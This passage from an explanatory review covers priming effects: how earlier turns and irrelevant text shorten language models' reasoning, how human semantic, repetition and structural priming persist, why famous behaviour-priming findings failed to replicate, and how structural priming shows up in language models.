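Earlier messages can change how a model reasons even when they are unrelated to the current question. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems, either alone or after the models had answered another problem in the same conversation. The table shows the results for the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

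| Model | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, second turn | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 12,364 | 4,722 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,638 | 1,353 | 84.1% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,762 | 4,476 | 78.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 12,927 | 3,334 | 89.6% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11,121 | 4,669 | 81.6% | 73.2% |

One earlier exchange shortened the reasoning by 58% to 74%, while accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points. The effect was much smaller on olympiad mathematics problems, where Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned slightly longer.

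Placing a long extract from Shakespeare before the question also shortened the reasoning. The models usually identified the extract as irrelevant and went on to the question. They took almost as long as usual to reach a first answer but spent less time checking it.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the irrelevant text still directly influenced the end of the reasoning. They took chains that Qwen3-32B had written after such text, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write up to 64 new ones. They varied the amount of irrelevant text in the prompt and kept the rest of the reasoning the same.

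| Irrelevant text in the prompt | Reasoning ended | New text contained "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% |
| About 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% |

The prompt directly caused this difference, and its influence lasted almost to the end of the chain. It affected whether the model stopped or checked again, which an opening "Okay" also seems to affect. But the effect was large with 16,000 tokens of text and only small with 128.

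Asking gpt-oss-120b for more thorough reasoning made it reason for longer on the olympiad problems, but the Shakespeare extract still cut the length by 51%, the same as without the request. Further training on examples with irrelevant text kept a small Olmo model's reasoning close to its normal length, although its accuracy still fell somewhat.

### Why conversations and chains of thought differ

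Conversations differ from chains of thought most obviously because they include the user's messages, which can change the subject, contradict the original instruction or bring in a different style. If a model drops its formal style after a user asks for a more conversational tone, it may be following the newer request, so the change doesn't always show that the original instruction has lost its effect. In a chain of thought, the model writes nearly all the text after the prefix, and that text often reinforces the prefix.

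Conversations also give a prefix more chances to work, because the model begins a new reply each turn. If a user keeps writing in French, each message prompts the model to use French, even when the user doesn't repeat the instruction. A chain of thought runs without these restarts unless someone interrupts it.

A system prompt may also persist because developers trained the model to obey it, and that training wouldn't help an opening word or a planted thought persist.

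Training can also leave a model poorly prepared for long conversations. In *DecIF* (2025), models trained on long chains of thought followed instructions better than other models in the first turn but lost this advantage in later turns. The researchers suspect this happened because each training example had only one turn.

The number of turns is also a poor guide to the amount of text. The eight rounds in Li and colleagues' experiment had to fit within 4,096 tokens, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking averaged 29,615 tokens of reasoning on a single olympiad problem. An instruction that fades over eight rounds may therefore fade over less text than one chain of thought contains.

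## Priming effects in people that replicate, and how long they last

Priming is the effect of an earlier stimulus, the prime, on a person's response to a later one, the target. Three kinds of priming appear reliably in laboratory experiments, unlike several famous priming effects on social behaviour. Semantic priming makes a word easier to recognise after one with a related meaning. Repetition priming makes a word or picture easier to identify the second time. Structural priming makes speakers more likely to reuse the form of an earlier sentence with new words.

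### Recognising a word after a related one

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high-school students pairs of letter strings. The students pressed one key if both strings were real words and another if they weren't. One student might see BREAD above BUTTER, and another might see NURSE above BUTTER. On average, the students took 855 milliseconds to respond when the words were associated and 940 milliseconds when they weren't. The unassociated pairs were rearrangements of the associated ones, so both conditions used the same words. Eleven of the 12 students were more than 30 milliseconds faster on the associated pairs.

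Twelve students is a small sample, but later evidence is much stronger. *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. A journal accepted the study's plan before data collection began, which limited the researchers' freedom to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants saw one string at a time and decided whether each was a word. They recognised a target such as CAT about 31 milliseconds faster after a related word such as DOG than after an unrelated one such as BUS (95% confidence interval 29.8 to 31.5).

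This is well below the original 85 milliseconds, but the two experiments differed. Meyer and Schvaneveldt used words that people very often associate with each other and showed both words of a pair at once. Buchanan and colleagues chose pairs by how similarly the words are used in film subtitles. Only about 19% of the pairs in a session were related, which gave participants little reason to guess what was coming.

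The average effect was 0.12 standard deviations of a participant's own response times, ranging from 0.09 to 0.15 across languages. If response times followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen response to a related target would be faster than one to an unrelated target only about 53% of the time. The effect is well established but too small to notice in a single response. It is also a poor measure of individuals. Comparing two halves of each participant's trials gave the priming score a reliability of only 0.08, where 1 would be perfect.

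Semantic priming weakens quickly. Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier project in English that varied the time between the start of the prime and the start of the target. For the strongest associates, the effect fell from 0.21 standard deviations at 200 milliseconds to 0.16 at 1,200 milliseconds. For other related words, it fell from 0.14 to 0.10. The extra second removed roughly a quarter of the effect. Some of the remaining effect may come from people using the extra time to predict the next word, rather than persisting from the first moments.

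An unrelated word between prime and target weakens semantic priming more than a short delay does. Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, cite experiments in which one such word reduced semantic priming by 30% to almost 100%.

### Identifying the same picture again

In a typical test of repetition priming, a participant names a series of pictures, such as one of a beagle. In a later session, the participant names the beagle again among pictures that are new to the experiment. The priming effect is how much faster people name the old pictures than the new ones.

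Cave (1996), in *Characteristics of Long-Lasting Repetition Priming*, showed each picture once and brought participants back 6 to 48 weeks later. After six weeks, they still named the old pictures 7.3% faster. A picture that normally takes 900 milliseconds to name would take about 66 milliseconds less, which is twice the average semantic effect in Buchanan and colleagues' data. The advantage shrank slowly with longer delays but remained after 48 weeks.

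Participants could also recognise some of the old pictures, so memory might explain why they named them faster. But *Very Long-Lasting Priming in Picture Naming* (1997), which reports the experiment, found that priming and recognition appeared to be independent. An earlier study by Cave and Squire provides stronger evidence. Patients with amnesia showed normal priming two and seven days after seeing the pictures, even though their conscious memory was severely impaired.

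The longest delays come from a different task, in which people try to identify a picture from fragments of it. Mitchell (2006), in *Nonconscious Priming After 17 Years*, mailed such fragments to people who had seen the complete pictures for one to three seconds in a laboratory 17 years earlier. They identified more of the pictures they had seen than of new ones, even when they didn't remember taking part in the original experiment. Control groups who had never seen any of the pictures did equally well on both sets, so the old pictures weren't just easier to identify.

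*Replication and extension of long-term implicit memory* (2018) found the same effect after an average of 13 years, for fragments of words as well as pictures. It found no priming on two other tasks, in which participants completed the beginnings of words or named members of a category. The researchers conclude that priming lasts this long for perception but not for meaning. But the study retested only 14 people, so it could easily have missed a small effect on the other tasks.

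Repetition priming is durable but narrow. In Cave's experiments, reading the word for an object didn't help people name its picture later. Having seen an earlier picture helped less if the new one showed a different example of the object, such as a retriever instead of a beagle, even though the answer was "dog" both times. Changing the picture's colour made no difference. Cave suggests that the effect depends on the features people need for the task, which for naming objects are mostly about shape.

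Merely seeing a picture did not always help people name it faster later. In one experiment, participants saw four pictures at a time and named the one that fitted a category, such as a bicycle for "transportation". They later named that picture faster than a new one, but showed no advantage for the other three. In a separate test, participants recognised those other pictures more often than chance, so they had seen and remembered at least some of them.

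### Reusing the form of a sentence

English speakers can describe many events in either the active voice ("A brick struck the car's windshield") or the passive ("The car's windshield was struck by a brick"). Bock and Griffin had students listen to one of these sentences, repeat it, and then describe a picture of an alarm clock waking a boy. Those who had just repeated the passive sentence were more likely to say something like "The boy is being awakened by a noisy alarm."

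The researchers presented the procedure as a memory test in which students had to notice repeated sentences and pictures. They also chose primes that shared no content words with the expected descriptions. Other trials used two ways of describing a transfer, such as "A boy is giving an apple to a teacher" and "A boy is giving a teacher an apple."

The effect depends on grammar, not just on the order of similar words. Bock and Griffin describe an earlier experiment in which "Susan brought a book to Stella" led speakers to use more sentences of the form "giving an apple to a teacher". "Susan brought a book to study" had no such effect, although its wording is almost identical.

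To measure how long the effect lasts, Bock and Griffin put unrelated sentences between the prime and the picture. Their first experiment, with 72 students, used zero, one or two of these sentences. Students chose a given form in 55% of their descriptions after a prime of that form and in 48% after a prime of the alternative form. The difference was 5 percentage points with no sentence in between, 8 with one and 7 with two.

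The second experiment, with 144 other students, used up to ten intervening sentences. The table shows the same difference in percentage points, with the approximate time from the start of the prime to the start of the description.

| Type of sentence | None in between (8 seconds) | Four (33 seconds) | Ten (72 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer ("to a teacher" or "a teacher an apple") | +12 | +7 | +10 |
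| Active or passive | +16 | −5 | +5 |

Bock and Griffin conclude that the effect did not consistently decline. The lack of a consistent decline is clearest for the transfer sentences. Averaged over both types, the effect was 14 points at first, about 1 point after four sentences and between 7 and 8 after ten. Each average has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the experiment can't establish whether the effect had halved by the end or not declined at all. It does show that some of the effect lasted for more than a minute while the students listened to and repeated other sentences. Bock, Dell and colleagues (2007) later replicated the persistence with participants who only listened to the primes.

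Structural priming is stronger when the prime and the target share an important word, such as the verb, but this lexical boost disappears much sooner than the priming itself. In *The decay of the lexical boost* (2022), 56 participants still showed structural priming after two intervening utterances, but repeating the noun no longer made it stronger. Earlier experiments with repeated verbs had also found that the boost faded sooner than the priming.

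Memory for the exact words may explain the boost. Bock and Griffin describe a study in which people answered questions such as "At what time do you close?" They tended to answer "At seven" if the question included "at" and "Seven" if it didn't. The tendency weakened after a single extra clause, and it was closely related to whether people could recall the preposition.

### Temporary activation or learning

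The two main explanations of priming make different predictions about how long it should last. According to the first, a prime leaves some items in memory temporarily active. *Positive mood enhances accessibility of unrelated concepts in the first language* describes the usual version for semantic priming, in which concepts form a network and activity in one spreads along the links to its neighbours. DOG therefore partly activates CAT, which then needs less input to be recognised.

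Activation has to fade quickly so that a speaker or reader can move on to the next word. In one influential model of speech production, 87% of the activation disappears within a second and the rest within the next. Activation that fades this fast could explain a benefit that weakens after one unrelated word, but not a preference for a sentence form 72 seconds later or faster picture naming after 48 weeks.

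The second explanation is that processing the prime slightly changes the system that processes it. This is learning, although the person needn't intend or be aware of it. Bock and Griffin describe a computer model that learns to produce sentences by adjusting the strengths of its connections. The model keeps making these adjustments when it processes a prime, and they reproduce most of the known patterns of structural priming, including its persistence.

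A simplified version of this idea shows why time alone would matter little. Let $p$ be a speaker's probability of choosing a passive sentence when both forms are possible. Each active or passive sentence moves that probability a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the form just used:

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta(x - p)$$

Here $x$ is 1 for a passive sentence and 0 for an active one. Immediately after the prime, the probability of a passive is higher by $\eta$ if the prime was passive than if it was active. After $k$ more active or passive sentences, the difference is $\eta(1-\eta)^k$. If $\eta$ is 0.07, the difference falls from 7 percentage points to 3.4 after ten such sentences. Any number of sentences that don't involve this choice leaves the difference unchanged.

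Bock and Griffin used intervening sentences of this neutral kind, such as "The books were expensive." A learning account therefore predicts that priming declines little or not at all across them, whereas an activation account predicts a rapid decline. Neither account explains why the effect would vanish after four sentences and return after ten, so the dip at four is probably noise.

If structural priming is learning of this kind, it shouldn't depend on remembering the prime. Bock and Griffin checked this with data from an earlier experiment. Participants later recognised the form of 66% of the priming sentences overall, and 67% of those that had influenced their descriptions. Bock and Griffin call this a weak test of whether priming is independent of memory for the prime, but it gives no sign that people copied sentences they consciously remembered.

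How long priming lasts doesn't fully settle whether it comes from lingering activation or from learning. A theorist could assume that activation lingers in the links between items rather than in the items, but a lasting change in the links is very hard to distinguish from learning. One sentence can also produce both effects, since memory for its words may briefly strengthen structural priming while a change in the speaker's preferences lasts longer.

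"Priming" refers to several effects that last for different lengths of time. One intervening word can nearly eliminate semantic priming, while repetition priming can last 17 years. Evidence that one of these effects is real or long-lasting therefore doesn't show that another is.

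## Behaviour priming in people and the failed replications

The boldest claim in priming research is that a brief cue can change what people do several minutes later in a seemingly unrelated task. They may notice the cue, but they don't realise that it affects them. This is a much stronger claim than that people recognise "nurse" a little faster after "doctor". Between 1996 and 2006, psychologists reported that words about old age made students walk more slowly, thinking about professors improved their answers to trivia questions, and reminders of money made them less helpful. Much larger experiments have since looked for such effects and mostly found none.

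### Words about old age and walking speed

In *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) argued that a situation can trigger social behaviour without a conscious choice. In their best-known experiment, 30 students at New York University made four-word sentences from sets of five scrambled words. For one group, the sets included words that Americans associate with old people, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle". None of the words referred to slowness. The experimenter then thanked each student and said that the lift was down the hall, and an assistant with a hidden stopwatch timed the first 9.75 metres of the walk.

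Students who had seen the age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 new students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. If the groups were equal in size, these differences are about 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations. With a difference of one standard deviation, a randomly chosen student who had seen the age words would be slower than one who hadn't about 75% of the time. The corresponding figure for semantic priming was 53%.

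The researchers questioned another 19 students after the word task to check whether they had noticed the cue. Only one saw a connection with old age, and that student couldn't predict how it might affect behaviour. In a separate experiment with 34 students, those who had unscrambled words about rudeness were more likely to interrupt the experimenter's conversation than those who had unscrambled words about politeness.

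In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the walking experiment in Brussels with 120 students, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The students walked the same distance in 6.27 seconds after words about old age and 6.39 seconds after neutral words. The spread of the times makes a slowdown of more than about half a second unlikely, whereas the original experiments had found a slowdown of almost a full second.

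Doyen and colleagues then tested whether the experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They told five of ten experimenters that the age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other five that the words would make people walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was an actor who behaved as predicted. The experimenters then tested 50 real participants, knowing which words each had received. They timed the participants with a stopwatch while the sensors recorded the true times.

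| What the experimenter expected | Timed by | After age words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded a difference of 0.63 seconds with stopwatches that the sensors did not detect. But this kind of error can favour one group only if the timekeeper knows who received which words, and Doyen and colleagues themselves describe the timekeeper in the original study as unaware of this.

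The sensor times are weaker evidence than is often assumed that the age words work only when the experimenter expects them to. The slowdown was 0.43 seconds in one half of the experiment and 0.06 in the other, but a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that those figures differ by less than two standard errors. Whichever words they had seen, participants took about 0.7 seconds longer to walk the distance if their experimenter expected slow walking, which suggests that people pick up cues from an experimenter's behaviour.

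*Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in FORRT's open database of replications, lists one other attempt to repeat the walking study, by Pashler and colleagues in 2011, which also failed.

### Professors, hooligans and trivia

*The relation between perception and behavior* (Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg, 1998) reported four experiments on general knowledge. Some participants first described a typical professor or thought about intelligence, and others described a typical soccer hooligan or thought about stupidity. The first group then answered more trivia questions correctly. In the fourth experiment, the first group scored 55.6% and the second 42.5%, a difference of 2.6 questions out of 20.

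The study also reported that the effect showed no sign of decay for at least 15 minutes, whereas semantic priming loses part of its strength within about a second. Longer priming seemed to work better, with a stronger effect after nine minutes of describing than after two.

The groups were small, however, ranging from about 10 to 32 people according to *Priming Intelligent Behavior* (Shanks, Newell and colleagues, 2013). Shanks and colleagues ran nine experiments of their own with 475 participants and never found the effect. In the largest, with 50 people per group, participants scored 40.5% after describing professors and 39.6% after describing hooligans. The trivia test could detect an improvement, since a financial incentive raised scores from 38.6% to 44.5% in another experiment.

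In one of the nine experiments, Shanks and colleagues told participants how the priming should affect their scores. One group listed differences between themselves and Albert Einstein and was told this should raise their scores. The other listed similarities between themselves and professors and was told this should lower them. The first group scored 33.8% and the second 40.0%, the opposite of what they had been told. With 16 people in each group, that reversal could easily be chance, but the result is no evidence that knowing the hypothesis produces the effect.

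O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) reported the decisive test in *Registered Replication Report*. Dijksterhuis helped design it, and the researchers fixed the procedure and analysis before collecting data. Participants spent five minutes writing about themselves as a professor or a hooligan and then answered 30 trivia questions. Forty laboratories took part, and the 23 that met all the requirements tested 4,493 participants in total.

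| Experiment | Participants | Advantage of the professor group |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors, first rerun | 178 | 2.5 points |
| Original authors, second rerun | 154 | 2.1 points |
| 23 laboratories | 4,493 | 0.14 points |
| All 40 laboratories | 6,454 | −0.02 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 23 laboratories runs from −0.71 to 1.00 percentage points. Even at the upper end, the professor group would gain less than a third of a question out of 30. Only two laboratories found a statistically significant difference, and in both the hooligan group did better.

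Among the 1,818 men tested in the joint project's 23 laboratories, the priming advantage was 0.01 points. Earlier reruns by the original researchers had suggested that the effect exists only in men, with advantages of 9.3 and 7.6 points, but those figures came from 37 and 59 men.

One result in the replication favoured the original claim. Participants who denied any link between the two tasks, or any influence on their score, scored 2.3 points higher after writing about professors, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.9. A real effect would produce this pattern if suspicion cancels priming. However, O'Donnell and colleagues asked about the link only after the trivia test, so both the writing task and the score could have influenced the answer. Removing people based on that answer can create a difference between initially equal groups. The figure also covers only a third of the participants, and in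 the full set of 40 laboratories it fell to 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

A finding of "no decay" is informative only after researchers have established that the effect exists. Without an effect, two noisy comparisons made 15 minutes apart can still look alike.

### Reminders of money

Vohs, Mead and Goode (2006), in *The Psychological Consequences of Money*, reported nine experiments on the idea that thinking about money makes people feel self-sufficient, so that they ask for less help and give less to others. Reminders of money included scrambled sentences, a stack of Monopoly notes and a screensaver of banknotes floating under water. The table shows the results of four experiments that used scrambled sentences.

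| Behaviour | Participants | After money words | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a puzzle before asking for help | 52 | 314 s | 186 s |
| Data sheets offered to code for the experimenter | 39 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Time spent helping a confused student | 44 | 67 s | 148 s |
| Donation to a student fund, out of $2 | 40 | $0.77 | $1.34 |

A third group in the puzzle experiment unscrambled neutral words near the Monopoly money and worked for 305 seconds before asking for help. In other experiments, people who had seen the banknote screensaver placed their chair farther from a stranger's and were less likely to choose to work with a partner. All nine experiments gave statistically significant results, usually with effects of 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations.

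The best-known replications tested a later study by Caruso, Vohs and two colleagues (2013), which reported that reminders of money increased support for free markets and social inequality. Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015), in *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?*, retested four of those effects with large samples and found an average effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 psychological effects with more than 6,000 people in a project called Many Labs. They also found no effect of money on support for the existing social system. FORRT's *Mere exposure to money increases endorsement of free-market systems and social inequality* records both attempts as failures. Schuler, Ivanov and Wänke (2017), in *Does Money Change Political Views?*, combined seven studies of their own and found no shift towards right-wing politics.

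These replications measured opinions, so they don't directly test whether money makes people less helpful. Caruso, Shapira and Landy (2017) came closer to the 2006 experiments by including a test of persistence. In three preregistered experiments with 4,649 people, they compared five kinds of money reminder. Four made people think about money, but none consistently changed any of the outcomes. This is strong evidence against a general effect of money reminders, although the helping experiments have had less scrutiny than the professor study.

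### How small samples produce false effects

An experiment with few participants can detect only large differences. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the difference in standard deviations must be at least

$$d_{\min} = t^*\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

to count as significant, where $t^*$ is close to 2 at the usual 5% level. For groups of 20, the minimum is 0.64. Any smaller difference, real or not, counts as a failure.

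Suppose that 100 laboratories test a cue that has no effect, with 20 people per group. By chance, two or three will find a significant difference in the predicted direction. If each laboratory instead measures five unrelated outcomes and reports only a significant one, its chance of having at least one to report rises to $1 - 0.975^5$, or about 12%. If only those laboratories publish, readers will find about 12 experiments that each show an effect of at least 0.64 standard deviations in the predicted direction, although the true effect is zero.

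Researchers can also make a result significant by leaving out unusual participants or testing more people until the difference is large enough. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as when a researcher tries several reasonable analyses and believes the one that fits the theory.

The money experiments show the pattern such selection would produce. Four of the nine compared two groups of roughly 20 people, and their effects were 0.63 to 0.66 standard deviations, almost exactly the minimum for statistical significance. If the true effect were 0.65, an experiment of that size would detect it only about half the time. Even if each of the other five had a 70% chance of success, the chance of all nine succeeding would be about 1%. Luck, unreported experiments and flexible analysis could each explain all nine successes, and the published results aren't enough to determine which did.

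The evidence is more direct for the 2013 money study. After their replication, Rohrer and colleagues learned that the original team had also found several null effects in the same line of research.

Word-recognition experiments are much less vulnerable to differences between people. As *Priming of Social Distance?* (2012) explains, they compare many responses from the same person under each condition. A slow reader is slow after both related and unrelated words, so the comparison removes the effect of reading speed. In the walking study, each student walked once, so having more naturally slow walkers in one group could be mistaken for an effect of the words.

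### Kahneman's letter

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped make behaviour priming famous. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he described the walking and money studies and told readers that "disbelief is not an option." A year later, after the first failed replications, he wrote an open letter to priming researchers. He called their field the "poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research" and urged laboratories to check one another's findings.

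Kahneman later gave up the defence. In 2017 he admitted he had put too much faith in studies with small samples, and in 2022 he called behaviour priming "effectively dead".

Psychologists still disagree about the letter. Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, accept that Kahneman probably meant well, but argue that his wording encouraged people to confuse failed replications with misconduct. They add that the original studies met the standards of their time and that journals then had little interest in publishing replications. This is a fair objection to accusations of fraud, but it doesn't make the original results more reliable.

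### Why meta-analyses still find an effect

In a meta-analysis, Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 352 results from experiments that used words as primes and found an average effect on behaviour of about 0.35 standard deviations. They judged that publication bias had little influence. Dai and colleagues (2023) found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations across 351 studies, and the effect remained after several corrections for bias.

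Vohs defended money priming in *Money Priming Can Change People's Thoughts, Feelings, Motivations, and Behaviors*, a review of ten years of experiments. Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016) replied that a count of successes is weak evidence if failures go unpublished. They ran several statistical tests on the money studies and found signs of selective publication or flexible analysis. Lodder and colleagues (2019) combined 246 money experiments and found an average effect size of 0.31, but concluded that publication bias was likely.

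An average effect of about 0.35 could arise without any real effect if half of the studies were selected successes averaging 0.7 and the other half found nothing. Corrections for bias are meant to detect this from the pattern of published results, but they depend on assumptions about which studies are missing.

The professor studies show how badly such a check can mislead. One common method examines the distribution of significant p-values (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect). A real effect should produce many very small p-values, whereas selection from noise should not. O'Donnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which 18 p-values from published professor-priming studies passed this test. The 23 laboratories then found an effect close to zero. A large experiment with a fixed plan, whose results are published regardless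 of outcome, deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on guesses about missing studies.

But such experiments have tested only a few of the effects in these meta-analyses. Replication Index, a blog highly critical of the field, notes that fewer than 25% of the social psychology results in a major 2015 project replicated. Sherman and Rivers object that replicators usually choose studies because they are famous or easy to run, so the failure rate in these projects may not apply to behaviour priming as a whole.

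### The defenders' replies

Bargh replied to Doyen and colleagues in a 2012 blog post, and one of his objections was correct. They had written that the original paper reported no precautions to keep the experimenter from knowing each student's condition, but according to the paper, the experimenter picked sealed packets at random. This weakens the idea that the experimenter's expectations produced the original result, but it doesn't explain why 120 people in Brussels showed no effect.

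Bargh also objected that the replication used too many age words and that its instructions drew attention to walking. The number of words can hardly matter, since the 1996 paper lists 28 age words for its 30 sentences and the replication used 30. Doyen and colleagues did direct participants to the end of the corridor, but they used the same procedure in their second experiment, in which some participants did slow down.

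Stroebe and Strack (2014) argued more generally that a replication can copy the words of the original and still fail to repeat it, because the same words may bring different ideas to mind in another country or decade. The cue has to activate the intended concept. This is a reasonable requirement, and some of the replications met it. When Doyen and colleagues asked participants to choose among pictures of four social groups, those who had seen age words chose the old person more often than chance. In the experiments by Caruso, Shapira and Landy, four of the five reminders made people think about money. The concept was active in both cases, but the predicted behaviour did not appear.

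Cesario (2014) argued that priming effects should vary with the people and the setting, so a failed replication may reveal a hidden moderator, an unknown condition that the effect depends on. On this view, researchers should show that they can repeat an effect in their own laboratory before others test it elsewhere. Vohs similarly attributed the failure to replicate the 2013 money study to differences between the experiments.

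Zwaan (2014) answered with a parable in *During the investigation*. One researcher rolls a die and gets a 20. Another copies every detail, including the beer drunk the night before, and gets an 11. The first replies that unknown factors must have differed and that the 20 is still an important finding.

The parable shows that people can explain away any failure by proposing a hidden moderator, but it doesn't rule out moderators. If a moderator differed between places, some laboratories in the professor replication should have succeeded and others failed. The results of the 23 laboratories, in 13 countries, varied no more than chance would predict. The highest upper limit of their confidence intervals was 8.6 points, below the original effect of 13.

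The average also limits how common the right conditions could be. Suppose the effect is 13 points in a fraction $f$ of laboratories and zero in the rest. The average is then $13f$. Since the upper end of the confidence interval is 1 point, $f$ can be at most about 8%, or fewer than two of the 23 laboratories. O'Donnell and colleagues also checked proposed moderators, including gender, country, group testing and familiarity with the word "hooligan", but the effect did not appear under any of them.

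The original researchers had in effect done what Cesario recommends by rerunning the professor experiment themselves. The advantage fell from 13 points to between 2 and 3.

Appealing to hidden moderators also weakens the theory. Bargh and colleagues presented automatic behaviour as a normal part of social life. If the effect appears only under rare conditions that nobody can specify in advance, it can't explain much of what people do, even if it is real.

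### What is refuted, weakened and still defended

The professor effect is the most clearly refuted. There could still be a tiny effect, but not one near 13 points, at least among students like those in the 23 laboratories. The evidence is similar for the claim that money reminders change political opinions.

There is less evidence on walking speed. Doyen and colleagues' first experiment makes a slowdown of a full second very unlikely in the people they tested, but no project on the scale of the professor replication has settled whether a small effect exists. The 2006 results on helping and money have lost most of their credibility because of their small samples and implausibly perfect record. This is a reason to stop relying on them, but it doesn't show that each one is false.

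Sherman and Rivers defend a different body of work, arguing that social priming is robust when researchers compare many responses from the same person. In the Weapons Identification Task, for example, people see a face and then quickly decide whether an object is a gun or a tool, and the race of the face affects their mistakes. These effects involve social stereotypes, but people respond almost immediately after seeing the face, so they don't support the claim that a cue changes behaviour minutes later.

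Sherman and Rivers are much more cautious about experiments that give different cues to different people, as all three famous studies did. They don't claim that these effects are generally real, and they say nobody knows how many would replicate if tested systematically.

The most plausible surviving claim is that a cue can strengthen something a person already wants to do. Weingarten and colleagues found larger effects when the primed goal mattered to the participant. Bargh and colleagues had suggested a similar limit in 1996, writing that a cue can trigger only behaviour that suits the situation. The evidence for this narrower claim still comes mainly from meta-analyses of published studies, so it needs a large, preregistered test like the one the professor effect failed.

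## Priming tests on language models and attempts to repeat prompt effects

Researchers have run several priming experiments from psychology on language models, using sentences or numbers as primes. Others have retested popular advice about prompts, such as being polite to the model. Many of the effects they tested are real but small on average, and few of the experiments measured how the effects change with distance from the prime or prompt.

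### Reusing the form of a sentence

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, tested whether models show structural priming. They generated about 1.3 million pairs of sentences from templates. In the main set, the prime and the target shared no nouns or verbs. One target was "The professor sent the tea to the band." The matching prime was "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", and the other prime had the same content in the other form, "A pilot bought an attorney a pie." The priming effect is

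$$\text{PE} = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

where $T_X$ is a target of form $X$, $P_X$ is a prime of the same form and $P_Y$ is the prime in the other form. This is a measure of direct influence, summed over the tokens of the target.

The models were GPT-2 and its relatives, with at most 2.7 billion parameters. Many showed a positive priming effect. In GPT-2 Large, the target was more probable after the matching prime than after the other prime in 81% of cases for passive sentences and 60.5% for active ones, with the two forms of transfer sentence in between. Without priming, the figure would be about 50%.

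Sinclair and colleagues measured the effect of distance by putting the prime in a four-sentence context and filling the other three positions with short sentences such as "You might come." Priming weakened as the prime moved away from the target. With three fillers in between, or about a dozen tokens, it was still fairly strong for active and passive sentences but had dropped sharply for transfer sentences. By contrast, Bock and Griffin's students showed almost as much priming with transfer sentences after ten intervening sentences as after none.

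The decline with distance is informative because the total length of the context stayed the same. The size of the effect at each distance is harder to interpret because, according to the published formula, the comparison prime had no fillers. A value near zero therefore needn't mean that priming had disappeared. The effect also grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five, but the comparison was always a single prime of the other form, so some of the growth may come from the longer context.

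Models also seem to depend more on particular words than people do. Nonsensical primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" still produce structural priming in people, but in GPT-2 Large they eliminated or reversed the effect for two of the four sentence forms. Repeating only small words such as "the" and "by" strengthened the model's priming considerably, although such words don't seem to drive priming in people. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found that when one form of transfer sentence shows stronger priming than the other in a wide range of newer models, it is typically the form that shows weaker priming in people.

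### Priming in text that models write

These experiments scored sentences the researchers had written. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven base models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters complete sentences such as "The student sent the...". The prime and the unfinished sentence were unrelated in meaning. The table shows how often the models used each form of transfer sentence, averaged over the seven models.

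| Text before the unfinished sentence | "A book to the man" | "The man a book" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence of another kind | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| A transfer sentence in the other form | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| A transfer sentence in the same form | 27.3% | 9.0% |

A matching prime tripled the use of the first form, from 9.1% to 27.3%. But a transfer sentence in the other form also raised it, to 19.9%, so most of the increase came from reading about a transfer in either form, and only about 7 points depended on the form itself. Without the other-form condition in the third row, the experiment would have overstated structural priming by more than a factor of two.

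Pucci and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label the completions, and it made many mistakes. For one model, only half of the completions it assigned to the first form were labelled correctly. The researchers also labelled a smaller sample of 100 completions per condition by hand. In this sample, the first form was again more common after a matching prime than after no prime in all three models they checked, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

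After a matching prime, the models used the second form 21% of the time when the unfinished sentence began with the last person mentioned in the prime, and 9% of the time when it began with someone else. This resembles the lexical boost in people. However, the comparison covers only matching primes, so opening with that person may have encouraged the second form regardless of the prime.

There is also evidence of semantic priming. Pucci and colleagues cite earlier work in which related words in the context changed models' predictions. They also cite Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), who found that overlap in meaning predicted semantic activation better in GPT-3 than in people. Neither finding shows how long the effect lasts.

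### Numbers that pull later estimates

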